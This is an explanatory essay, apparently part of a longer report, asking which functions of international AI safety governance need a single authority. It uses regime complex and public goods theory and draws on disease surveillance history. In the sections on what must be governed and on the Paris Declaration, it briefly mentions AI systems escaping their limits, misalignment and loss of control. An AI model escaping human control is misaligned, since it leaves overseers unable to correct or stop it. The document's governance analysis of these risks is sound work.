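# Which functions of AI safety governance need a single international authority

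## What is a regime complex, and who governs advanced AI today?

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, agreements and institutions through which governments and companies try to keep the most capable AI systems safe. No single institution is in charge of it, and none can overrule the rest. The European Union has a statute, as do California and New York. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies have a voluntary code, and the United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly conference. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries agreed to found an organisation in Shanghai.

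Political scientists call an arrangement of this kind a regime complex. Whether it is good enough for AI probably depends on the task. Several institutions may be able to share some of the work of keeping AI under human control without much loss, while other parts may fail unless a single authority does them. It therefore helps to divide the work into functions, meaning the jobs that governance must get done regardless of who does them, such as collecting accident reports.

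### Regimes, regime complexes and fragmentation

In 1982 the political scientist Stephen Krasner defined a "regime" as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Orsini (2023) recounts in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* that scholars mostly studied regimes one at a time, such as the Antarctic Treaty or the World Trade Organization. Kal Raustiala and David Victor found in 2004 that this did not work for plant genetic resources, because agreements on biodiversity, intellectual property and agriculture all contained rules on who may use a seed and who profits from it. They coined the term "regime complex" for this arrangement, meaning a set of institutions that govern the same subject and partly overlap, with none ranked above the others.

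*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala 2018) identifies the lack of hierarchy among institutions as the key political feature of a regime complex. The number of institutions hardly matters so long as there is more than one. Inside a country, rules often conflict, but a court, a legislature or ultimately an election can settle which rule wins. Between countries there is usually no agreed way to do so. Some institutions do claim supremacy. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above other treaties, and the European Union's Court of Justice puts European law and human rights obligations above conflicting international law. But these claims can conflict with each other, and states can and do contest both.

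Suppose one international body judged an AI model safe to release and another judged it too dangerous. In a regime complex, no higher authority could tell the developer which judgment counts.

Orsini and two co-authors proposed in 2013 to drop hierarchy from the definition of a regime complex and to require instead that three or more regimes interact in ways that people recognise as potentially problematic. Alter and Raustiala reject this change, arguing that overlapping claims to authority matter even before the institutions interact. Alter and Raustiala's definition is more useful for AI, because several of the bodies below are so new that they have barely had time to interact, yet it is still unclear which would prevail.

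Some scholars prefer the term "fragmentation" for much the same thing, the division of a subject among institutions that differ in scope, membership or rules. Orsini explains that they doubted these patchworks had enough structure to be called complexes. In ordinary use, the word also implies criticism. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese and British academics led jointly, finds "signs of fragmentation" in AI governance and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations to remedy this.

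The complaint has some merit. Where several venues compete, a state or a company can choose the institution whose rules suit it best, a practice known as forum shopping. Business groups did this when they used trade and intellectual property venues to resist the biodiversity convention's rules on sharing benefits from genetic resources. A state that likes none of the venues can found another. Germany and a handful of allies founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because Germany thought the International Energy Agency neglected renewables. But institutions in a complex sometimes settle into a division of labour, and Orsini cites studies in which small states and campaign groups did better in such a setting than their size would suggest. Not every international problem produces a complex. Alter and Raustiala give air traffic control as a case of simple coordination, where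 the concept is generally not needed to understand what states do.

### What has to be governed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers often identify such models by compute, the number of arithmetical operations a developer uses to train or run a model. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system's behaviour serves and the goals its developers or users intended. A misaligned system may be highly competent. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, as could carelessness or a deliberate release.

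Six functions bear on preventing it:

- Monitoring and scientific assessment track what AI systems can do and how far the methods for controlling them work. Without them, governments would learn of a dangerous ability only when somebody used it.
- Incident reporting collects cases in which a system escaped its limits or nearly did, so that the next developer can avoid the same failure.
- Safety testing looks for dangerous abilities and for misalignment before a developer relies on a model or releases it.
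- Verification of compute checks, by inspection, measurement or records, who is training large models and on what scale. A promise to hold back is worth little if rivals cannot check it.
- Emergency response contains a system that is already out of control, which may mean cutting off machines in several countries within hours.
- Setting and enforcing limits decides what nobody may build or run, and what happens to those who do it anyway.

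### The bodies that govern advanced AI

The bodies that touch on these functions differ a good deal in membership, and even more in legal force.

| Body | Who belongs or must comply | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | None; government institutes compare methods and test models jointly |
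| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | Advisory; the panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | None; a forum for discussion |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 states and the EU, with a wider group of supporting countries | Voluntary code of conduct for developers |
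| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the EU's 27 member states, wherever they have their seat | Binding law, with fines |
| US state laws, notably California's and New York's | Large developers of frontier models that operate in the state | Binding law, with civil penalties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, among them China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Founding treaty; signature in July 2026 |

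The United States launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it was later given its present name. It is a network in Alter and Raustiala's sense, in which domestic officials exchange information and practices but generally claim no authority as a group. The two UN bodies that the General Assembly set up in 2025 do not issue orders either. Much of the AI regime complex therefore consists of bodies that could disagree without putting anyone under conflicting orders.

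The binding rules already diverge. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds is therefore subject to the extra duties in the EU but falls below California's threshold. The US Congress can override a Californian statute, and EU law prevails over the law of a member state, but no such hierarchy exists between the EU and California.

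The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, leading AI and technology firms signed an accord they called "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that aims to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's report gives no date for the agreement to take legal effect, and signature alone does not usually bring a treaty into force. The report also describes no power to inspect, set standards or impose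 penalties.

Accounts differ on how the organisation relates to the United Nations. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. The next day, in a speech quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. These descriptions can both be accurate. The reports name none of the Network's founding states as members, so the two groups seem to operate in parallel rather than compete for the same members.

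### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

The latest text involving both governments and AI companies came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France held in Paris and by video. According to the French presidency's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), the participants included the leaders of eight other states, the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the heads of seven AI companies.

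The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Other counts exist because the text stayed open for endorsement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but it includes ten companies, the same nine plus Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society groups.

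The signatories made three commitments.

The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. It will cover dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". The signatories see a role for the Network in making results comparable across countries. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress test results.

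The next commitment, on responsibility, requires all signatories to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. Policy makers recognise that the law must make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have ways of stopping any model they control, even while it is still in training or only their own staff use it. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practice. They acknowledge the danger of removing a model's safeguards, but wish to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.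 Within their own companies, they accept the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, rigorous adversarial testing and reporting lines that protect their researchers.

The last commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. The signatories call rapid alerts essential and see value in agreeing how to classify incidents. They also want companies and governments to exchange timely information, among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, failures of AI control and other warning signs. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with this work.

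The Declaration sets no deadline or penalty and creates no new institution. In the preamble, the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the matters that urgently need results, but the Prime Minister of Canada published a version without the word. The difference may matter little in practice, since the word does not appear in any of the Dutch text's three commitments.

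The absentees from the Paris Call matter more than the signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States took part without signing and that China, Google and Meta did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from the list. The Call therefore does not bind, even morally, either of the two states where developers build most frontier models. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks teeth, and points out that it sets no shared risk limits. That criticism is fair if the Call is judged as a set of limits, but the Call has more substance as a plan for common tests and incident categories.

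Governments kept adding agreements. A week later, officials from ten countries signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Japan and the United Kingdom signed both texts. The Paris signatories cite five earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process and a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, and the United Kingdom wants a further agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027.

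### Four meanings of "a single authority"

The Paris signatories state in their preamble that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone. Hardly anyone would disagree, but this leaves open whether some functions need one body in sole charge. People who call for "a single authority" over AI can mean at least four things, which differ greatly in how much power states would have to give up.

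A shared definition is an agreed vocabulary, list or unit of measurement that many bodies can use. Petrol stations in a country all sell by the same litre, even if they have different owners. For AI, this could be one agreed meaning of "serious incident" or one way of counting training compute.

A shared ledger is a single pooled record that someone can use to compute a total, whoever gathers the entries. If two people spend from a joint bank account in different towns, they need a combined record to know whether the next payment will clear, because even careful notes of one person's spending leave out the other's.

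A single decision-maker is one body whose decision settles a given matter at a given time. A football match, for example, has one referee because the players need one answer on whether the ball crossed the line. Another referee may be in charge on the next pitch, and somebody else may take over next week.

A single organisation carries out the whole function itself. In many towns, for example, one water company owns the reservoir and pipes, treats the water, reads the meters and mends the leaks.

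Shared definitions can exist without a central decision-maker, and a decision-maker can exist without an organisation that does the work. The Paris text goes some way towards shared definitions, with its common standards and its aim of aligning how incidents are classified. Its public repository might grow into a partial record of test results. The text names no decision-maker above the national authorities and no organisation to do the work for them.

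## What would make a function impossible to divide among institutions?

A function is hard to divide among institutions if its value drops sharply when they carry it out separately. That depends largely on how their contributions combine, which economists have studied through the theory of public goods. A public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from. Global public goods, such as a stable climate, also benefit countries that pay nothing towards them, so every government has a reason to let the others pay. A government can overcome this free-riding among its own citizens with taxes, but no authority can tax states.

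Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply public goods theory to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays the whole cost of its own safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety. They add that some states may have enough to gain that they would supply a share of it whatever other states do.

### How contributions combine

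In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into five types:

- Single best effort: the result depends on the largest contribution, or max(x₁, …, xₙ). If one country can deflect an asteroid, everybody is safe.
- Weakest link: the result depends on the smallest contribution, or min(x₁, …, xₙ). A disease that survives in one country is not eradicated.
- Aggregate effort: the result depends on the total, or x₁ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way.
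- Mutual restraint: the result depends on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons.
- Coordination: the result depends on countries doing the same thing, such as measuring time in the same way.

The formulas predate the book. The economist Jack Hirshleifer added the minimum and the maximum to the usual sum in 1983, as Arce and Sandler (2001) recount in *Transnational public goods*. His example of a weakest link was a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe every islander is.

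Suppose three states contribute 9, 6 and 1 units of effort, and a donor can pay for 3 more units in one of them.

| Contributions | Single best effort (max) | Weakest link (min) | Aggregate effort (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 9, 6, 1 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 units to the strongest: 12, 6, 1 | 12 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 units to the weakest: 9, 6, 4 | 9 | 4 | 19 |

If the good is a research breakthrough, the donor should back the leader. For a dike, money spent on the leader is wasted, while the same money spent on the weakest state raises the result from 1 to 4. For emission cuts, the total is 19 whichever state gets the money. The cases also require different information. Someone who wants to use the best research only has to find it, while someone adding up emission cuts needs every state's figure, in the same unit and without double counting.

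Restraint and coordination do not fit neatly into the table. When each breach of a ban does a little damage, the breaches add up, but when a single breach can ruin everybody, restraint becomes a weakest-link problem because the most reckless participant determines the result. Coordination depends on whether participants' choices match, not on how much each one contributes.

Disease eradication is all or nothing. If every state needed to contribute at least 5 units to eliminate a disease, raising the weakest state's contribution from 1 to 4 would save lives there but would not achieve eradication. Arce and Sandler think that less strict forms are more common. They class treaty enforcement as a "weaker-link" good, in which the smallest contribution counts most but extra effort elsewhere still helps a little. They class treaty verification as a "better-shot" good, in which the largest contribution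 counts most but the second largest still adds something. If they are right, a second team of treaty monitors is worth having even if it is not as good as the first.

In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) places global public goods on a spectrum from those that one country can supply to those that need every country. Climate policy falls in between because it needs many countries, but not those like Monaco whose emissions hardly matter. Anomaly also thinks Barrett stretches the framework too far when he applies it to human rights and cloning, where people disagree about whether the outcome is good. The same caution applies to limits on AI. Nearly everyone would like to avoid losing control of AI, but a government that expects to win a race to develop it may not want a limit on racing.

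Different parts of AI safety belong to different types. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, treated the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a single best effort, because one successful programme could solve it for everybody. It treated preventing any country from seizing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. Even the technical problem changes type once a solution is found. One laboratory may discover how to control such a system, but the discovery protects people only if every developer capable of building one uses it.

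### Complete coverage and a single organisation

Several organisations can share a job even when one gap would ruin the result. If the lowest effort determines the outcome, efforts of 9, 6 and 1 give a result of 1 whether they come from three organisations or from three branches of one. On Hirshleifer's island, ten villages could each build a stretch of the dike and stay dry, provided that the stretches meet and none is too low. If a single company built the dike and forgot a stretch, all the villages would flood. The villages need an agreed height, a map that assigns every metre to somebody and, ideally, someone to inspect the dike.

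Many national health services did much of the work of eradicating smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, although the World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign and its leadership probably mattered a good deal. Barrett reports in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, and that the poor countries where it persisted bore two thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Foreign donors supplied about $100 million, roughly a third of it under a binding vote of the WHO's assembly. The world gained about $1.35 billion a year from eradication.

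The centre also could not close every gap. The task force's preface suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a pause in Sudan's long civil war, and the WHO had no authority to stop the war. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, nearly every state belonged to the WHO and was bound by its health regulations unless it opted out. But the regulations required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China did not break them by keeping the outbreak secret.

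Gaps often come from incentives, and creating a new organisation does not by itself change them. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each supply 0, 1 or 2 units of a weaker-link good, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both supply 2, each gains 4. But a country that cuts back to 1 while the other stays at 2 gains 4.5, so full provision does not last. The stable outcome is that one country supplies a single unit and gains 1, while the other supplies nothing and gains 3. To fix this, somebody has to change the payoffs with money or penalties.

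A central body has one advantage here because it can move resources to the weakest participant, which donors acting separately may not do. Barrett calls the voluntary contributions to smallpox eradication "miserly", although the return was enormous. This is an argument for a common fund and for someone to decide where the money goes, but not for one organisation to run every clinic.

Single best efforts do not require a central authority either. Suppose three states would gain 50, 30 and 10 from a discovery. If it costs 40, the first state has reason to pay for it alone, much as Americans developed the polio vaccines that the whole world now uses. If it costs 70, no state will pay alone, but together they would gain 90, so they need an agreement to share the cost. That agreement can end when the work is done.

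### Hierarchy and the division of labour

If a function can be divided, the way institutions divide it still matters. The political economists Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt compare regime complexes by their hierarchy and differentiation. Hierarchy is the extent to which institutions accept another institution's right to set the rules, which may rest on law but can also develop through habit and deference. Differentiation is the extent to which institutions do different jobs or cover different regions. Unlike Alter and Raustiala, Henning and Pratt do not define regime complexes as lacking hierarchy, so they can ask how much difference hierarchy makes.

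Henning and Pratt's main prediction is that states' behaviour will comply best with the rules when a regime complex has both hierarchy and differentiation, and worst when it has neither. A state that dislikes a rule can escape it by forum shopping, but only if another institution offers a substitute. Hierarchy makes escape harder because the senior institution can bring the others into line, and differentiation does so because it leaves no substitute.

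International financial regulation has both hierarchy and differentiation. More than twenty bodies under the Financial Stability Board set standards in areas such as banking, accounting and securities, and states do relatively little forum shopping. Biodiversity governance has neither, and its overlapping rules have not stopped the rapid loss of species. Peacekeeping has hierarchy without much differentiation, since regional organisations do similar work but rely on the UN for money and legal authority. Climate governance has many specialised bodies but no accepted authority above them, and its results are patchy.

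Henning, Pratt and their collaborators examined eight further regime complexes, and the outcomes mostly matched the predictions. Euro-area crisis lending did better than expected, apparently because governments made the lenders work together. These cases give the predictions decent but not strong support, because scholars usually know the outcome when they judge how hierarchical a complex is. Compliance also doesn't guarantee a good result, since states can comply fully with a weak rule.

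A good division of labour among institutions can partly replace a superior authority. Hierarchy also has drawbacks, because when members of the senior institution deadlock, no other institution can step in, and unhappy states eventually set up a rival. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp raised a similar worry about slow and brittle institutions in their work on centralising AI governance.

*Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) shows why substitute institutions can weaken cooperation. In a simple example, policies range from 0 (very lax) to 1 (very strict), and a state left alone would choose 0.5. The state's loss from a stricter policy equals the distance it moves up the scale. If an institution offers it a benefit worth 0.4 for meeting a standard of 0.8, the state complies, for a net gain of 0.1. If a second institution offers the same benefit for a standard of 0.6, the state chooses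 that one instead, for a net gain of 0.3, and its policy improves by only a third as much.

The result reverses if the stricter institution offers enough extra value. If meeting the 0.8 standard brought a benefit of 0.7, the state would come out 0.4 ahead and choose the stricter institution. Pratt thinks election monitoring works like this, because approval from strict monitors is a better signal of an honest election. The data fit that half of the theory, since more overlap among monitors was associated with deeper changes in state policy. In development finance, where lenders offer similar loans, Pratt expected overlap to weaken reform but found no discernible effect. The model allows for no change, but this finding does little to confirm a race to the bottom.

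### When states choose to integrate regimes

States sometimes merge arrangements that began separately. In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue that only negative spillovers between issues push states to do this. A spillover is negative if cooperation on one issue gets in the way of cooperation on another, and positive if it helps. The usual view was that both kinds push states towards integration. Johnson and Urpelainen tested their theory on environmental regimes.

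Two regimes can stay separate and still both benefit when work on one issue helps with the other. But if that work does harm, the people responsible may have no reason to stop until someone considers both issues together.

AI safety work has both positive and negative spillovers. Better incident reports should help safety testers choose what to test for, and testers need only access to the reports for this, without a merger. Blomquist and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a body that spreads safety knowledge widely may undermine one that tries to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Johnson and Urpelainen's argument implies that states should feel more pressure to merge those two bodies than to merge reporting and testing.

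The theory describes what states tend to do, which may not be what works best. It also concerns merging different issues, whereas the question here is usually whether several bodies can share one job. Still, it gives a reason to distrust the common argument for centralisation that two activities belong in one organisation because they help each other.

### A test for divisibility

These theories suggest four questions to ask of any function. Each points to a different kind of single authority, or to none.

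| Question | What the function needs if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do conflicting answers destroy its value? | A shared definition, or agreement on whose answer counts |
| Must somebody add up totals across bodies? | A shared ledger |
| Must somebody make a decision only once? | A single decision-maker for that decision |
| Does a gap in coverage defeat the purpose? | Complete coverage, by one body or by many |

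Conflicting answers are harmful when a person would be better off with either answer alone than with both. Two rules about which side to drive on, for example, are useless on the same road. But two doctors who disagree may save a patient from a wrong operation, because the patient has time to ask a third. Even where conflicting answers are harmful, a shared definition may be enough without a single authority. No world traffic authority ordered Gibraltar to switch sides of the road in 1929, or Sweden in 1967. Barrett notes that both switched to match their neighbours and reduce accidents.

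When a limit applies to a total, institutions that each see only part of it can miss a breach, as with the joint bank account. Suppose a fleet may catch 100 tonnes of fish a year, and it lands 60 tonnes in each of two ports. Each harbour master sees a catch well under the limit, but the fleet has caught 120 tonnes. The ports have to combine their records and use the same name for the fleet, but each can keep its own harbour master.

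One authority must make a decision when two orders cannot both be carried out and there is no time to reconcile them. For example, a ship cannot turn to port and to starboard at the same time. As with the referee, the officer in charge can change, but the crew needs to know beforehand who takes over, because a period with no one in charge may be as dangerous as a dispute between officers.

Some functions are still useful with gaps in coverage, as a library is without some books. A function is harder to divide among institutions if a gap would cancel most of its benefit, as a missing section does in a dike. Such a function needs a complete list of what its institutions must cover, and someone responsible for each item. If the institutions draw up their lists separately, each may assume that another is covering an item that none of them has listed.

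A function can fail several of these tests at once, and then it needs several remedies. None of the four directly justifies a single organisation that does all the work, but there can be other reasons for one. Particle physicists share CERN, the European laboratory that governments set up under a 1953 treaty, because the machines cost more than one country would probably pay. Scarce experts or secret information might also be reasons. The need for common rules, records or decisions is not enough, so anyone who proposes a single organisation for AI should be able to say which of these other reasons applies.

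### What the historical record can show

Arms control, public health and aviation offer the best evidence on how these arrangements work in practice. It is weaker evidence than it looks.

In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett lists one successful eradication, of smallpox, and failed attempts against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of institutions from the effects of other differences, including large differences in the biology of the diseases.

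Institutions that survive are also over-represented in the evidence. If governments set up ten networks to share a task and six collapse within five years, a researcher who studies only the remaining four may conclude that networks usually work. Unified bodies that failed early are overlooked in the same way, so the bias does not clearly favour either arrangement.

Nobody has run a controlled comparison in which one authority handles a task in half the world while several handle the same task in the other half. Treaties that look comparable may differ in important ways. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did little about greenhouse gases. Barrett credits much of the difference to design, because Montreal threatened countries that didn't join with trade restrictions and Kyoto placed limits only on rich countries.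 Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, since the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Both explanations fit the outcomes, so comparing the two treaties can't show how much design mattered.

Governments also often choose to join agreements that require little change from them. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European states promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels. Arce and Sandler report that the states had on average made two thirds of that cut before negotiators framed the treaty. Someone who compared 1980 emissions with the final result would credit the treaty with the full 30-point cut, although at most about 10 points of it were still to come.

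Pratt therefore proposes to judge regimes by the change they cause in state policy. For each state, one takes the policy expected with the regime and subtracts the policy expected without it, then adds up the differences:

Depth of policy adjustment = Σᵢ (E[policyᵢ | regime] − E[policyᵢ | no regime])

Here E is the expected value and the sum runs over all states. Nobody observes the second term, so we have to guess what policy a member state would have outside the regime. Pratt acknowledges that the effects of membership are hard to identify because states do not join at random. The measure is still far better than counting treaties or secretariats. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force and had its own institutions, yet Barrett doubted that it would reduce global emissions even if every party fully carried it out.

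A change in policy can also miss its purpose, so a claim that a function "survived fragmentation" should rest on outcomes, not on whether an institution still has a budget and an annual meeting. The function survived if several institutions shared it, none could overrule the rest, and it still delivered its result under serious strain. For accident reporting, this means that the people able to prevent the next accident learned of the last one in time. For verification, it means that inspectors detected cheating early enough for other states to respond.

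Under this definition, one clear case of a function that succeeded while divided among institutions refutes the general claim that such a function must have a single authority, though it does not prove that the function could also be divided for AI. A failure under divided authority proves less, because the division may not have caused it. For example, health officials gave up on eradicating yellow fever after researchers found that monkeys in the forests of Brazil carried the disease, an obstacle that no arrangement of institutions would have removed.

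## Do monitoring and scientific assessment need a single body?

Public health has the longest record of international monitoring, and no single body has ever done all of it. Monitoring disease resembles monitoring AI because a new disease can appear anywhere, and the people who see it first may have reasons to keep quiet.

### How the world notices a new disease

Since 1952, the WHO has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories, now named the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. National Influenza Centres in about 130 countries collect samples from patients and send some of them to a small group of Collaborating Centres, which study how the viruses are changing. ProMED, which started in 1994, is far less formal. Doctors and members of the public report unusual illnesses, and expert moderators decide what to email to subscribers. GISAID, a database that a non-profit organisation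 opened in 2008, holds genetic sequences of influenza viruses and, since 2020, of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Its users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data.

| Disease | Date | Channel | What it picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 27 November 2002 | GPHIN, a Canadian system that scans news | Chinese reports of influenza in Guangdong province |
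| SARS | 10 February 2003 | ProMED | A second-hand account of deaths and closed hospitals in Guangzhou |
| SARS | 11 February 2003 | Chinese government | 305 cases and 5 deaths, in a report to the WHO |
| SARS | 19 February 2003 | Influenza network | H5N1 bird flu in a Hong Kong family, unrelated to SARS |
| COVID-19 | 30 December 2019 | ProMED | Notices from Wuhan about pneumonia of unknown cause |
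| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | WHO office in China | A statement on the Wuhan health commission's website |
| COVID-19 | 10–12 January 2020 | GISAID and the online forum Virological | The genome of the new coronavirus |

Unofficial channels were first both times. The influenza laboratories detected neither disease first, as expected, since neither is influenza. In 2003 their discovery of bird flu in Hong Kong gave investigators a false lead. GISAID came last because nobody can post a sequence until someone has obtained a sample. All of these channels were slow compared with the spread of the virus. The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002, 86 days before the ProMED message.

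For detection, the date that matters is the earliest one:

T = min(t₁, …, tₙ)

Each t is the day one channel notices the outbreak. Detection is a single best effort in Barrett's terms, even though the formula takes a minimum, because the earliest date is the best result. A mediocre extra channel can't make T later, and it can make T earlier when somebody blocks the better ones. China's government kept quiet about SARS at first, but a rumour in an internet chat room for teachers led to the ProMED message.

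Extra channels produce extra false alarms, and someone has to check them. Since 2007, revised health regulations have let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. It makes sense for one body to make these requests, since answering many monitors separately would distract a health ministry from managing an outbreak.

Identifying the SARS virus also took several laboratories. In February 2003, Chinese scientists announced that chlamydia bacteria were the probable cause. On 17 March the WHO linked 11 laboratories in nine countries, which compared their results as they worked. On 16 April the WHO announced that the cause was a new coronavirus. If the first laboratory had had sole authority to identify the cause, doctors might have gone on treating patients for the wrong disease.

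### One recipe for the flu vaccine

The network does make one choice on everyone's behalf. Twice a year, in February and September, the WHO convenes experts to review the network's data and recommend which viruses the next season's flu vaccines should contain. It invites its own laboratories, the regulatory laboratories that work with them and specialists in animal influenza (WHO, 2026). For the southern hemisphere's 2027 season, the experts chose three viruses for vaccines grown in eggs and a slightly different three for vaccines made by newer methods, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. The WHO had recommended the same viruses for the northern hemisphere in February, in its *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026).

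Manufacturers need about six months to make a season's flu vaccine, mostly in hens' eggs. Before they start, laboratories have to adapt the chosen viruses so that they grow well, and prepare the reagents that measure the strength of a dose. If two large buyers chose different versions of one virus, a factory would have to make both in the time it has for one, and it could not ship one buyer's leftovers to the other. It is therefore usually better for everyone to agree on a decent choice in February than to wait until April for a better one that only half of them adopt.

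The WHO's choice is not binding. The European Medicines Agency then issued its *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) on 26 March, after its experts considered the WHO's surveillance data, and amended them on 5 May. National and regional regulators license each vaccine and judge its safety and quality, and governments decide whom to vaccinate. The WHO is a single decision-maker here mostly because regulators defer to it, which is the kind of hierarchy by habit that Henning and Pratt describe.

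A bad choice of strains affects many countries at once. A flu variant, subclade K, appeared too late for the 2025–26 vaccines. This caused a mismatch between the vaccines and the viruses in circulation, the influenza researcher Danuta Skowronski told CIDRAP in *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*. The variant also appeared too late for the next vaccines in Australia and South Africa. Several committees would probably have missed it too, since they would have faced the same deadline. If countries had chosen different strains, they might have spread the risk, but only among viruses that laboratories already knew.

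### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Around the turn of the year, Indonesia stopped sending its virus samples to the WHO network, and sharing remained irregular for years. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without the government's consent. Indonesians could expect to wait behind richer buyers for any such vaccine.

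Other monitors could not fill this gap. People can email rumours out of a country, but only Indonesia could release the virus samples held in its hospitals and laboratories.

In May 2011, the WHO's members settled the dispute with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential through the network. A vaccine maker that receives them signs a contract with the WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it produces to the WHO. Companies that use the network also together pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year.

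The framework covers only influenza, and its contracts apply to physical samples. Vaccine designers can now often work from a genetic sequence instead. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the genome's release, without a sample of the virus.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is supposed to extend the bargain to other diseases and to sequences. An annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing will set the terms, but the members have not finished it, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they do. In May 2026, they gave themselves another year to finish, as Buder (2026) recounts in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. In July, the African states and the EU each proposed a model. Both models would have a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, recognise existing sequence databases and bind users by contract. They differ on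 where samples and data should be held, on what conditions laboratories may share them, and when users start to owe something in return. The negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with the WHO negotiating the rest with each company.

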